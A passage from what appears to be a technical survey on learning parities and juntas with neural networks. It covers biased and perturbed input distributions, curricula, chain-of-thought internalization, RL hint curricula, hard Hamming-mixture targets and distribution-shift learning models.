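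The exponent of d doesn't depend on k, but the required width is proportional to s^(−(k+1)) and the number of steps to s^(−2(k+1)). For k = 5, reducing s from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the width by about 16,000 and the number of steps by about 240 million.

For an experiment, Cornacchia and colleagues trained all layers of an ordinary network with 512 hidden neurons on the target

x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆,

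with 50 coordinates and s equal to 0, 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. With uniform inputs (s = 0), the test error dropped at first, as the network learned x₁, and then stayed on a plateau. The plateau gradually disappeared as s increased. With up to 175 coordinates, training time also grew more slowly with d when s was larger. This target is much easier than a 6-parity, since each term adds at most three new coordinates to the previous one, so the experiment doesn't test the hardest case.

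Medvedev and colleagues adapt the theorem to positive distribution shift. They draw the means from the full range between −1 and 1, and mix the resulting biased inputs half and half with uniform ones. About d examples are enough for a k-junta with fixed k, and the guarantee applies to uniform inputs. But if a share η of the labels is wrong, the theorem only bounds the error by C_k(η + ε^(c_k)), where C_k and c_k are unspecified constants that depend on k. The error can be made as small as desired when the labels are noiseless, but with noisy labels the bound may exceed ½, the error rate of random guessing.

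In their experiments, noise was less of a problem. One target was a 9-junta over 50 coordinates, the product of a parity of seven coordinates and a factor that is −1 only when two other coordinates are both −1. They trained a standard two-layer network for 100,000 steps with 0%, 2% or 5% of the labels wrong, and it learned far more efficiently from the mixture than from uniform inputs. Training used 6.4 million examples, far fewer than the roughly 2.5 billion ways to choose nine coordinates out of 50. With a similar 7-junta, the advantage of the mixture grew as they increased d.

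Medvedev and colleagues also show that the means can be fixed if the learner isn't a neural network. They construct one fixed training distribution on which an algorithm learns every k-junta from about dk + 2^k averages, each accurate to order 2^(−k), even with noisy labels. They leave open whether gradient descent can learn juntas from a fixed distribution.

### Coordinates that depend on each other

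All these theorems need coordinates that are independent, at least once the means are fixed, but the features in most real datasets are correlated. Kalai and colleagues (2009) took a first step beyond independence, which they call learning from diversity. Each example gets its own p, drawn uniformly between ½ − c and ½ + c, and each of its coordinates is then +1 with probability p. They had in mind patients of different ages or emails of different lengths, where age or length affects many features at once. Every coordinate has mean zero over the whole dataset, but the coordinates are correlated, and decision trees of depth about log d are learnable in polynomial time. With c = ½, this is the distribution that Medvedev and colleagues use for half of their training inputs in the parity theorem for networks (Section 4).

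*Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) allows much more general dependencies. In a *Markov random field*, a graph links the coordinates, and each coordinate is independent of all the others given the values of its neighbours. A product distribution is a field with no links. The adversary picks the field, and the probability of each input is then multiplied by 1 + α_i for every bit i that is set, where α_i is drawn uniformly at random between −σ and σ. This makes each bit slightly more or less likely to be set but doesn't change the links.

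Ranking features by their covariance with the label no longer works when coordinates are dependent. Suppose the label is x₁, and x₂ is an irrelevant coordinate that equals x₁ in 90% of inputs. If both have mean zero, the covariance of x₂ with the label is 0.8, so x₂ looks highly relevant. Chandrasekaran and Klivans solve this by comparing only examples that agree on all of a coordinate's neighbours. Among examples with x₁ = +1, the label is constant, so its covariance with x₂ is zero. Among examples with x₂ = +1, x₁ still varies, and its covariance with the label is 0.36.

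They prove that this test is correct in general. For an irrelevant coordinate, the covariance is exactly zero for every setting of its neighbours. For a relevant one, the random perturbation makes the covariance large enough to detect for at least one setting, with high probability. Once the algorithm has found the relevant coordinates, it tabulates the label for each combination of their values. If the graph is unknown, existing methods can recover it from unlabelled inputs, and the same graph can be reused for any number of prediction tasks on the same data.

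The algorithm needs a number of examples that is polynomial in 2^(g+k) and σ^(−k), where g is the largest number of neighbours of any coordinate, and that grows exponentially with the strength of the links. Ten neighbours have 1,024 settings to check, which is manageable, but 30 have about a billion, most of which would never occur in the data. The result therefore covers correlated features when each one depends directly on only a few others. The algorithm isn't gradient descent, so it remains unproved that a neural network would separate relevant features from their correlates in this way.

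Some randomness is necessary, because a non-uniform distribution can be hard too. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, shows that no polynomial-time algorithm learns juntas on log d coordinates for every input distribution, assuming that *learning with errors* (LWE) takes exponential time. LWE is the problem of telling noisy linear equations modulo a large number from random ones, and much of modern cryptography relies on its hardness. The assumption also implies that the known methods, which take time d^(O(log d)), are close to the best possible. An adversary who controls the distribution exactly can therefore keep juntas hard, but in the theorems on perturbed inputs, random changes to the distribution remove that control.

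### How rare the hard cases are

Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that "high-complexity cases are rare", which holds when the target is fixed and the means are random. They point out that for any fixed means there are still hard targets. An example is the product of x_i − μ_i over k coordinates, which has no terms of lower degree under those means. Section 8 discusses whether real data resembles a random perturbation.

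Even for a fixed target, "rare" depends on the size of the perturbation. Take a k-parity whose means are uniform between −s and s. The logarithm of |μ_i| averages ln s − 1, so a typical mean has size s/e, or about 0.37s. The first-order signal of a relevant coordinate is the product of the other k − 1 relevant means, leaving out a factor that is close to 1 unless the coordinate's own mean is near ±1. Its typical size is therefore

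(s/e)^(k−1).

For a 5-parity this is (s/e)⁴, or 0.018 at s = 1. The random error of an average falls to the same size after 1/0.018² examples, or about 3,000. The table gives this number of examples for other cases and compares it with the number of candidate supports for d = 100. Reliably telling 100 coordinates apart would take tens of times more examples.

| s | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
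| 1 | 3,000 | 66 million | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.5 | 760,000 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10⁵⁴ |
| 0.02 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10⁸¹ |
| candidate supports | 75 million | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |

At s = 0.1, finding the support of a 5-parity from first-order signals takes 3 × 10¹¹ examples. Checking all 75 million candidates against a few dozen examples would be far quicker. The last row, s = 0.02, matches the example in Kalai and Teng's abstract, where each bit is 1 with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Their theorem is correct for that range, but its polynomial bound is very large.

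The table also shows how much better a well-chosen bias is than a random one. At s = 1, each additional relevant coordinate multiplies the number of examples by e², or about 7.4. For k = 20, a random bias therefore requires 3 × 10¹⁶ examples, while the best common bias from Section 2 requires a few thousand.

These values are typical, but individual draws vary widely. The product of four independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, is below ε with probability ε(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6), where L = ln(1/ε). For a 5-parity, the signal from a given relevant coordinate is therefore less than a tenth of its typical size in 13% of draws, and detecting it then takes more than 100 times as many examples.

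The numbers in the table hardly depend on d, whereas the corresponding numbers for uniform inputs grow like d^(k−1). The two are comparable when s is about 1/√d (0.1 for d = 100), where the formula gives d^(k−1) times a constant. Kalai and Teng expected this, and wrote in a footnote that learning would likely be as hard as with uniform inputs if the input means were within about 1/√d of the uniform value.

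In practice, the threshold can be higher. In Section 4's experiments, a network learned a 5-parity over 100 coordinates from about a million uniform examples. Based on the table, random means would help that network only if s were at least about one half. A smaller s would help with a million coordinates, where learning a 5-parity would require on the order of 10²⁴ uniform examples and s = 0.1 would reduce this to roughly 10¹³.

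## Easier tasks and intermediate steps as a curriculum

Biased inputs change which examples a learner sees, but not the correct label for each input. Other curricula change what the learner is taught, by starting with shorter versions of the problem or supplying partial answers before the final one. These methods can also make parities easy to learn, but their success is weaker evidence about the effect of the input distribution, because anyone who writes the partial answers must already know which bits the parity depends on.

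Partial products make a parity much easier to learn. Suppose the relevant coordinates are i₁, …, i_k, and each uniform input comes with the running products z₁ = x_i₁, z₂ = x_i₁x_i₂, and so on up to the label z_k. The product z_(t−1)z_t equals the t-th relevant coordinate, so the learner only has to find the matching column of the data. A wrong column matches on all of m examples with probability 2^(−m). For d = 100 and k = 20, there are at most 1,980 possible wrong matches, and 20 examples rule them all out in 99.8% of cases. With only the final labels, the learner needs at least 69 examples and has to search through 5.4 × 10²⁰ supports.

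### Compositions of permutations

Shorter problems can be just as informative. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with k hidden permutations π₁, …, π_k of N elements. Each input contains k further permutations σ₁, …, σ_k and a starting element x, and the label is the element reached by applying π₁, σ₁, π₂, σ₂ and so on to x. The task imitates questions that combine given facts with background knowledge. For example, if John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, working out when John plays requires knowing that quarterbacks play football.

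Wang and colleagues prove that an SQ learner that sees only full-length examples needs either a number of queries exponential in k or an exponentially small tolerance. Yet about kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations.

The reason is similar to the one for parities. Suppose a guess agrees with the hidden permutation π_i on a_i of the N elements. Because the input permutations are random, the guess gives the right answer more often than the chance level of 1/N by

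(N − 1)/N × ∏ (a_i − 1)/(N − 1).

A random permutation agrees with π_i on one element on average. If a guess has 15 of 16 permutations right and the last one agrees with the true one on exactly one element, the formula gives zero, so the guess does no better than chance. For N = 5 and k = 16, the root-mean-square advantage of a random guess is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and measuring an effect that small takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ examples.

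Shorter compositions remove this difficulty. In the version that Wang and colleagues use for training, a composition can start at any step i and any element j. A one-step example then has the label σ_i(π_i(j)), and since the input contains σ_i, π_i(j) can be computed from the label. With N = 5 and k = 16 there are only 80 such values, and about 400 random one-step examples are enough to see them all. The one-step examples therefore determine the whole solution. The theorems concern whether gradient descent can find it and combine the steps.

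Wang and colleagues use a transformer with log₂k + 1 layers. The first layer learns single steps, and each later layer joins two shorter compositions into one of twice the length. The model trains on compositions of 1, 2, 4, …, k steps in turn. Each stage makes one gradient update to the attention weights, which determine where a layer takes information from, and one to the output weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about k⁴N⁶ examples per stage are enough, which is about a billion for N = 5 and k = 16.

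Wang and colleagues prove the same guarantee when compositions of all lengths appear together from the start, so the shorter ones don't have to come first. An untrained layer attends equally to every position, so its output contains no signal, and the layers above it have zero gradient until it has learned its part. The layers therefore learn in order even though the data are unsorted. The mixture gives all lengths equal weight, so easy examples are never rare, and Section 4's main argument for sorting the data doesn't apply.

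The proofs fix the value matrices, which determine what each layer copies. These matrices contain no information about the hidden permutations. But Wang and colleagues show that the matrices' gradient would vanish if they started at zero, so it remains open how training would find them. In an experiment that trained all the weights of a standard transformer, a mixture of 100,000 examples with one, two and four steps was enough for the network to learn four-step compositions. The same network failed when it trained only on four-step examples.

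### Writing out the partial parities

Language models often produce a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate results, before the final answer. Kim and Suzuki proved in 2024 that transformers can learn parities efficiently from data that include such chains, but their trained network has to write out the steps for every new input. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a network can then learn to omit these steps.

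Their training uses 0/1 bits and has k phases. In the first phase, the data contain the input and all running parities z₁, …, z_k, and the network learns to predict each z_t from what comes before it. The data for phase t omit the first t − 1 running parities, so the network has to predict z_t directly from the input. It can already compute z_(t−1), which differs from z_t exactly when the t-th relevant bit is 1. The error therefore identifies a single missing coordinate, so the network never has to search through whole sets of relevant bits. After phase k, it outputs the full parity in one step.

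The theorem requires on the order of d gradient steps and d³ examples per phase, ignoring logarithmic factors, and guarantees the correct answer on every input. But the network is much simpler than a real transformer. It has one layer of linear attention, followed by a fixed zigzag function that equals 0 at even integers and 1 at odd ones. If the weights are 1 for relevant coordinates and 0 for the others, this function turns the weighted sum of the coordinates into the parity. As in the model of Malach and colleagues in Section 2, training therefore has to find the support but not learn how to compute a parity. The proof also relies on rounding all weights to whole numbers after each phase, though a test with d = 20 and k = 9 worked without rounding.

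From the second phase on, the loss counts only the prediction at the last input position, which has no access to the running parities still in the data. For this position, the procedure amounts to a curriculum of targets that starts with a 1-parity and adds one relevant coordinate at a time. It presents the terms of a staircase as separate targets, whereas biased inputs put them all in a single target.

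The paper calls its theorem the first provable analysis of successful internalization, but *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proved a similar result six months earlier, for k proportional to d. That proof uses log₂k layers and the same number of stages, with slightly more than d² examples per stage. For d = 128 and k = 64, this is about 100,000 examples in total, compared with about 130 million for the k-phase procedure, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in both.

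*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) lets the order of the steps vary from one example to the next. Matching single columns then no longer works, because z_(t−1)z_t can equal a different relevant coordinate in each example. If the order is random, the relevant coordinates can still be identified, because the average product of z_(t−1)z_t with each of the k relevant coordinates is 1/k, while with an irrelevant coordinate it is zero. In the paper's experiments, transformers learned noiseless parities from such data, and the number of examples and the training time grew roughly in proportion to k.

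Chains of thought also seem to help when the parity is over all input bits, so there is no support to find. For this case, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning bound with intermediate steps than without them.

### Hints for an ordinary network

*Learning through Internalization* also tests partial parities on a standard network, with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each. The target is a 12-parity over 25 uniform coordinates, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The network receives the running products z₁ to z₁₁ as hints, through 11 additional inputs. With all hints present, the label is z₁₁ times the last relevant coordinate, which is only a 2-parity. The curriculum then replaces the hints with random bits one by one, starting with z₁₁, until none are left.

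Tsilivis and colleagues compared this curriculum with direct training, which never includes useful hints, and with a mixture that draws the number of hints at random for every batch. All three runs used 600,000 steps with 64 fresh examples per step, and were tested without hints. Direct training failed, while both the curriculum and the mixture learned the parity. As with the permutations, the easy examples were necessary but didn't have to come first. They were also common in the mixture, where one batch in twelve contained every hint.

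The failure of direct training is an empirical result that the SQ bound doesn't explain. There are only 5.2 million possible supports, few enough for a computer to check them all. Batches of 64 correspond to a tolerance of about 1/8, for which the bound is roughly 81,000 queries, while a single gradient step on this network computes about 4.3 million averages.

The input bits stay uniform throughout this experiment, and the rule for the final label stays the same. But the hints depend on the support and enlarge the input, so the paper classes the method as a generalized form of positive distribution shift. A chain of thought is even further from a change in inputs alone, because it also changes what the network has to output.

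### Losing accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

A network that has learned to skip the steps may be less reliable than one that writes them out. To test this, *Learning through Internalization* uses semiautomata, machines that read one symbol at a time and update their state by a fixed rule. Most of the semiautomata in the experiments keep a running sum modulo n. For n = 2, the final state is the parity of all the input bits, so there is no hidden support.

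Small transformers failed to predict the final state after 15, 20 or 25 steps when they trained only on final states, but succeeded when they trained on all intermediate states. Gradually removing the intermediate states during training often produced networks that predicted the final state directly with more than 95% accuracy. In a comparison for n = 3, 5 and 7, removing the earliest states first worked in about a third of the runs, while removing the latest states first worked in none.

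Tsilivis and colleagues then tested the networks on sequences in which larger symbols were more common than usual. For n = 2, each bit was 1 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. Networks that wrote out every state lost little or no accuracy. Those that answered directly succeeded far less often than on familiar sequences. In the runs tracked during training, accuracy on unfamiliar sequences fell as more states were removed from the chain.

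The likely reason is that a network that answers directly rarely trains on the sums on which the test depends. Networks trained on sparse inputs failed on uniform ones in Section 3 for the same reason. A network that writes each state only adds two numbers at a time, and it sees every combination of them during training. A network that answers directly has to get the right result for the whole sum, but only 0.2% of sequences of 25 uniform bits contain 20 or more ones, compared with 62% of the biased test sequences. The theorem avoids this problem because its zigzag function is correct for every sum from the start, and the paper also mainly attributes the difference to this fixed function.

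When Tsilivis and colleagues trained a network on chains of all lengths at once and specified how long its answer should be, the same network could either answer directly or write out every state. When it wrote out every state, it was more accurate on unfamiliar sequences than the network trained with the curriculum.

### Hints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often rewards a language model only when its final answer is correct. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each right with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability p^n. For p = ½ and n = 16, that is once in 65,536 attempts. A curriculum can reveal all but the last step at first, so half the attempts succeed, and then reveal less as the model improves.

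Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, analyse this idea for a pretrained model whose possible reasoning steps form a tree. At each step the model chooses among about d branches, all equally likely at first. For a parity, each branch is the next coordinate to multiply in. A random chain of thought is completely correct with probability of order d^(−(k+1)), where the extra factor of 1/d accounts for stopping at the right point. A wrong chain still produces the right final bit half the time, so the reward barely distinguishes correct chains from wrong ones.

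Without a curriculum, choosing the right first coordinate raises the expected reward by an amount of order d^(−(k+1)), and detecting this takes about d^(2k+2) attempts. The curriculum either trains the model on chains of increasing length or gives it the beginning of a correct chain and shortens that beginning over time. At every stage, the right choice then raises the expected reward by an amount of order 1/d, and about (k + 1)d² attempts are enough in total. For d = 8 and k = 3, these formulas give about 17 million attempts without a curriculum and 256 with one. In a simulation of this size, Bu and colleagues needed about 1.6 million and 76, respectively.

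The lower bound applies to a single gradient step based on final rewards, and other methods can do much better. In the simulation, for example, one could check all 56 possible supports. The theorem also assumes that the model can already multiply two bits and that training changes only one attention matrix. During the curriculum, the reward depends on whether the model has computed the parity of the first few relevant coordinates, so whoever sets the reward must know the support.

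Bu and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), competition mathematics (MATH) and planning problems (Blocksworld). The table shows the percentage of problems it solved at least once in K attempts, averaged over nine values of K from 1 to 256.

| | before fine-tuning | no curriculum | increasing length | decreasing hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
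| Countdown | 18.5 | 36.0 | 40.5 | 42.6 |
| MATH | 16.5 | 36.3 | 38.2 | 33.8 |
| Blocksworld | 5.1 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. The curricula added at most seven points, and the decreasing-hints curriculum did worse than no curriculum on MATH. These results don't show the exponential advantage in the theorem, which assumes a model that starts by guessing every step.

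*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, which reveals the beginning of a known solution and rewards the model for completing it. AdaBack adjusts the length of this hint separately for each problem. If the model's average reward over several attempts reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, AdaBack reveals less of the solution next time, and otherwise it reveals more.

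Amani and colleagues tested AdaBack on a task made of linked parities. The input has 16 bits x₁, …, x₁₆, and the output consists of 16 pairs (y_i, z_i). The model may choose y_i freely, but z_i must be the parity of x_i, y_i and the previous z. A model that knows only the format therefore produces a correct output once in 65,536 attempts. They first trained a billion-parameter model on 1,024 worked solutions. With standard reinforcement learning, the reward then stayed at 0.1, the amount given for a correctly formatted answer. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations.

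Amani and colleagues attribute this to the number of correct completions. A worked solution shows only one choice of y_i for each input. When the model completes a solution itself, it can try both values of y_i, and each requires a different z_i. This difference reveals that y_i is one of the three relevant bits, which leaves only a 2-parity to learn. The argument is informal, since it treats each z_i as a separate learning problem. It also depends on a checker that can grade outputs missing from the dataset. Grading these outputs in effect gives the model membership queries, which make parities easy to learn even without a curriculum.

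Amani and colleagues also ran R3, an earlier method that mixes partial solutions of all lengths. On the linked parities, R3 reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations. This seems to favour ordering the lengths over mixing them, but AdaBack also adapts to each problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The differences were small on real mathematics problems. The billion-parameter model solved 39.2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K with AdaBack and 41.5% with R3, but on the harder problems in DeepScaleR it solved 9.0% with AdaBack and 6.6% with R3.

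AdaBack's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was largest where the model had little relevant experience. On GSM8K problems that Amani and colleagues rewrote in base 7, AdaBack reached 24.5% accuracy, compared with 14.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning, with both methods starting from a model trained on worked solutions. AdaBack didn't help models that soon solved nearly all their training problems without hints.

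### When biased inputs make the steps harder to learn

Yin and colleagues prove that biased inputs and intermediate steps can interfere with each other. They use the support-dependent inputs from Section 2, where a share u of the inputs is drawn uniformly and the rest have all their relevant coordinates equal. The chain of thought multiplies the relevant coordinates in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, until one value is left. At each step, the network has to find which two earlier values to multiply.

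Suppose the first step is the product of coordinates a and b. Multiplying this product by x_a·x_b always gives 1. Multiplying it by the product of any other pair of relevant coordinates gives an average of 0 on the uniform inputs and 1 on the rest, or 1 − u overall, where u is the share of uniform inputs. The gap between the right pair and these other pairs is therefore u. If there are no uniform inputs, every intermediate product equals 1, and all pairs of relevant coordinates fit equally well. The network may then use some coordinates twice and leave out others, and its answers would be correct on the training inputs but wrong on uniform ones.

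The signal for finding the support changes in the opposite direction. With only the final label and an even k, it is 1 − u (see Section 2). The inputs that separate relevant coordinates from irrelevant ones therefore make it harder to tell which relevant coordinates belong together. Yin and colleagues prove that training with a chain of thought always fails at u = 0 and converges more slowly for every u below 1 than for uniform inputs.

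They conclude that a chain of thought can be worse than answering directly, but the comparison is uneven. Their direct network has a fixed activation function, built for the known k, that turns the average of the relevant coordinates into their parity. The corresponding function in the chain-of-thought network can multiply only two values. The results also cover only one way of dividing the parity into steps.

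The method is also sensitive to mistakes in the steps. Flipping half of the training labels for a single step makes training fail, and for k = 64 that is less than 1% of all intermediate labels. Yin and colleagues tested 35 combinations of shifted inputs and wrong steps with d = 128 and k = 64. Test loss was lowest with purely uniform inputs, except when 40% of the labels were wrong in each of the first two steps. They note that the theorem applies only when d is astronomically large.

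A similar problem arises with ordinary biased inputs, which don't depend on the support. If a learner replaces one coordinate of the correct pair with a wrong one, the product is wrong only when the original coordinate and its replacement differ. They differ in half of uniform inputs but in only 4.9% of inputs with μ = 0.95. For d = 100, a learner that checks every pair against noiseless steps needs about 17 uniform examples to identify the right pair with 95% confidence, and about 170 biased ones. The bias that makes a 20-parity learnable from its final labels therefore increases the number of examples needed by a learner that also sees the steps, although 170 is still far fewer than the roughly 49,000 that Section 2 gives for final labels alone.

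## Targets that stay hard under these methods

Biased inputs help with parities because the same rule determines the label of every input, so the support a network finds on sparse inputs is also correct for dense inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed targets without this property to show that a curriculum doesn't always help.

### Hamming mixtures

A *Hamming mixture* combines two parities, here over disjoint supports S and V. The label is χ_S(x) if at most εd of the d coordinates equal +1, and χ_V(x) otherwise. Suppose d = 4, S = {1, 2}, V = {3, 4} and ε = ¼. The input (−1, −1, −1, +1) has one coordinate equal to +1, so its label is x₁x₂ = +1. Changing the first coordinate to +1 brings the count to two, so the label becomes x₃x₄ = −1.

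The next table shows which parity determines almost all labels when d = 100 and the threshold is 25 or 75.

| inputs | coordinates at +1, on average | threshold 25 | threshold 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/40 | 2.5 | χ_S | χ_S |
| p = 1/2 | 50 | χ_V | χ_S |
| p = 39/40 | 97.5 | χ_V | χ_V |

With the threshold at 25, a curriculum that starts at p = 1/40 leads the network to the wrong support. If S and V each have 20 coordinates, each coordinate in S has a covariance of size 0.037 with the label during this phase, and those in V have practically none. After the switch to uniform inputs, only about one input in 3.5 million still has the label χ_S, and χ_S predicts the other labels no better than chance. Even given S and the fact that V doesn't overlap with it, a learner would still have 3.5 × 10¹⁸ candidates for V, compared with 5.4 × 10²⁰ at the start.

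Cornacchia and Mossel state a theorem about every schedule that has a bounded number of phases and ends with uniform inputs. For each such schedule, there is a Hamming mixture that noisy gradient descent can't learn with polynomially many steps, weights and levels of precision. This holds for any fully connected network whose initialization treats all coordinates alike. The mixture depends on the schedule, so the theorem doesn't give a single mixture that is hard for all schedules. In the table, the threshold of 25 is easy with a curriculum that starts at p = 39/40, because nearly all labels equal χ_V in both phases.

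The theorem limits the correlation between the trained network and the target on uniform inputs to about

(AT√P/τ) × (d^(−k_V/2) + e^(−dδ²)) + 2k_S k_V/d.

As in Section 4, A is the clipping threshold, T the number of steps, P the number of weights and τ the noise level. The supports S and V have k_S and k_V coordinates, and δ is the distance from ε to the nearest value of p in the schedule. The proof compares the real training run with a simplified one in which the early labels all equal χ_S and the later ones all equal χ_V. The two runs differ only on inputs that fall on the unexpected side of the threshold set by ε, and e^(−dδ²) bounds their effect. In the simplified run, the early phases contain no information about V, so they amount to an unusual initialization, and Abbe and Sandon's bound for uniform inputs applies to the rest of training.

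For d = 100 and supports of 20 coordinates, the last term alone is 8, so the formula rules nothing out. It becomes informative when d is large, k_V grows with d, and both supports stay much smaller than √d. Cornacchia and Mossel also prove a version without the last term, for mixtures where S lies in the first half of the coordinates and V in the second.

The theorem also seems to need a condition that its statement omits. The proof works only if ε lies between ½ and every earlier value of p, which is impossible when some early phases have p below ½ and others above it. This matters because, as the table shows, a schedule with phases at 1/40, 39/40 and ½ includes an early phase with the same parity as the uniform inputs, whether the threshold is 25 or 75. A network that keeps what it learns in both early phases should therefore be able to learn either mixture.

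### The conjecture about gradual schedules

Cornacchia and Mossel conjecture that every Hamming mixture can be learned in polynomial time with a well-chosen gradual schedule (Section 3). They believe the same for targets with any bounded number of parities, each applying to its own range of counts. Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation. In the closest experiment, the Degree-Curriculum of Section 3, Abbe and colleagues gradually raised the limit on the number of −1s, but the targets were ordinary parities.

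The conjecture is plausible for two parities, because a schedule that runs from p = 0 to p = 1 passes through strongly biased inputs on both sides of the threshold. With three parities, the middle one can remain hard to learn. Suppose one parity applies when fewer than 25 of 100 coordinates are +1, another from 25 to 75, and a third above 75. Uniform inputs nearly always fall in the middle range. Biased inputs fall there regularly only if p is roughly between ¼ and ¾, so |μ| is at most about ½. At such a bias, finding the relevant coordinates of a 20-parity takes at least about 3 × 10¹³ examples, and the number grows exponentially with k (Section 2). A gradual schedule passes through the middle range but never produces a strong signal there, so the broader conjecture looks doubtful for parities much larger than log d.

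Biasing half the coordinates in the opposite direction removes the problem. If 50 coordinates have mean 0.95 and the other 50 have mean −0.95, the number of coordinates at +1 averages 50 with a standard deviation of only 1.6, so practically all inputs fall in the middle range. Reversing the sign of the second group turns these inputs into ordinary biased ones and changes the parity by at most its sign, so each relevant coordinate again has a covariance of size 0.037 with the label. About 49,000 examples are enough to find all 20 relevant coordinates, and adding uniform inputs lets a network learn the function too. Hamming mixtures are therefore hard for curricula that vary one common bias, but not for every choice of training inputs (unless a threshold is close to d/2, where uniform inputs contain both parities).

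### Targets with several terms

Sums of parities present a different difficulty. Abbe and colleagues also tested three such targets in the Section 4 experiments, again with 100 coordinates and μ = 0.98. They used both fresh examples at every step and fixed datasets in which 1% of the inputs were sparse.

| target | benefit of training on sparse inputs first |
|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | fewer examples and steps |
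| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆x₇x₈x₉x₁₀x₁₁ | faster learning of the first term only |
| ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆) | hardly any |

For the second target, Abbe and colleagues counted the steps until the loss fell below 0.26. A network that has learned the first term but not the second has a squared loss of (½)² = 0.25 on uniform inputs, so it can pass this threshold without learning the second term. They conclude that their curriculum mostly helps with the term of lowest degree. In the third target this term is x₁x₂, which a network can learn easily even from uniform inputs.

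The sparse inputs do contain information about the other terms. For all three targets, each coordinate that appears only in the longer or later term has the same covariance with the label on sparse inputs,

½μ⁵(1 − μ²) = 0.018.

This term adds one new coordinate in the first target, six in the second and four in the third. The first target is therefore a small staircase once the network has learned x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, while the other two require a large jump.

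The network probably found the new coordinates even when the curriculum failed. The sparse phase ended when the training loss fell below 0.01, whereas a network that ignored the new coordinates would have a loss on fresh sparse inputs of at least 0.054 for the second target and 0.037 for the third. The main difficulty must then be in the later phase, where the network has to use these coordinates to compute a second parity correctly on dense inputs. A single parity can be computed by counting the relevant coordinates at −1, but these targets require two separate counts.

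Abbe and colleagues suggest adding phases with progressively more −1s, or choosing the next examples based on the network's progress. They haven't tested either idea on these targets.

### What the training distribution may depend on

Both kinds of target are hard for particular curricula, but some other training distribution might make them easy. To study how much freely choosing the training distribution can help, Medvedev and colleagues define three versions of positive distribution shift and compare them with the standard *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") model, in which the training and target distributions are the same. In every version, the learner must run in polynomial time and come within any desired ε of the lowest error possible in the class.

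| version | how the training distribution is chosen |
|---|---|
| f-PDS | it may depend on the target function and on the target distribution |
| D-DS-PAC | it may depend on the class of functions and on the target distribution, but not on the target function |
| R-DS-PAC | as in D-DS-PAC, but someone first draws the distribution at random from a collection of distributions |

D stands for deterministic and R for randomized. Parities are learnable in the D version (Section 4). The theorem about gradient descent for juntas requires the R version because it relies on random means (Section 5).

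The f-PDS version allows the cheating described in Section 2, in which the frequencies of certain inputs encode a description of the target. For a circuit, the description lists the gates and their connections. Each of the description's r bits has its own input, which has probability 3/(5r) if the bit is 1 and 2/(5r) if it is 0. With r = 1,000, a learner has to distinguish probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0004 for each of 1,000 inputs, and about a million examples are enough to get every bit right with 99% probability.

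Every function that a polynomial-size circuit computes is f-PDS learnable, even with noisy labels. This result has little bearing on ordinary training, because whoever chooses the distribution must know the whole circuit.

### The link to membership queries

A learner that makes membership queries (Section 5) can be adaptive or non-adaptive. An adaptive learner can use earlier answers to choose its next query. A non-adaptive learner must choose all its queries before seeing any of their labels, which makes it nearly equivalent to a learner with a well-chosen training distribution.

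If a class is D-DS-PAC learnable, a non-adaptive learner can draw inputs from the training distribution, request their labels and run the same algorithm. Conversely, given a non-adaptive learner, we can make the training distribution uniform over its queries and draw examples until every query has appeared. For example, the 100 queries from Section 2, each with a single coordinate at −1, identify any parity over 100 coordinates, and it takes about 519 random draws on average to see them all. In general, m queries require about m log m examples. If labels are noisy, the learner can draw each query many times and take a majority vote.

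When the list of queries is fixed, this procedure gives D-DS-PAC learning. When the learner generates the list at random, the training distribution is random too, which gives R-DS-PAC learning. Medvedev and colleagues summarise the relations as follows, where an arrow means that every class learnable on the left is also learnable on the right:

PAC → D-DS-PAC → R-DS-PAC ↔ non-adaptive queries → adaptive queries.

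Parities with noisy labels separate PAC from D-DS-PAC, if learning parity with noise is as hard as most researchers believe. In 2007, Feldman sketched a separation between adaptive and non-adaptive queries, but only for artificial classes. Nobody has shown whether R-DS-PAC is stronger than D-DS-PAC.

Results about queries directly add to the classes that can be learned with a suitable training distribution. The table shows what is known when the labels have random noise.

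| class | sufficient choice of training distribution | result for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| parities | fixed for the class | proved, with a fixed distribution |
| juntas | fixed for the class | proved up to a constant factor in the error, with a random distribution |
| decision trees of depth about log d | random | open |
| DNF formulas, on uniform target inputs | random | open |
| polynomial-size circuits | dependent on the target | proved only for a specially built network |

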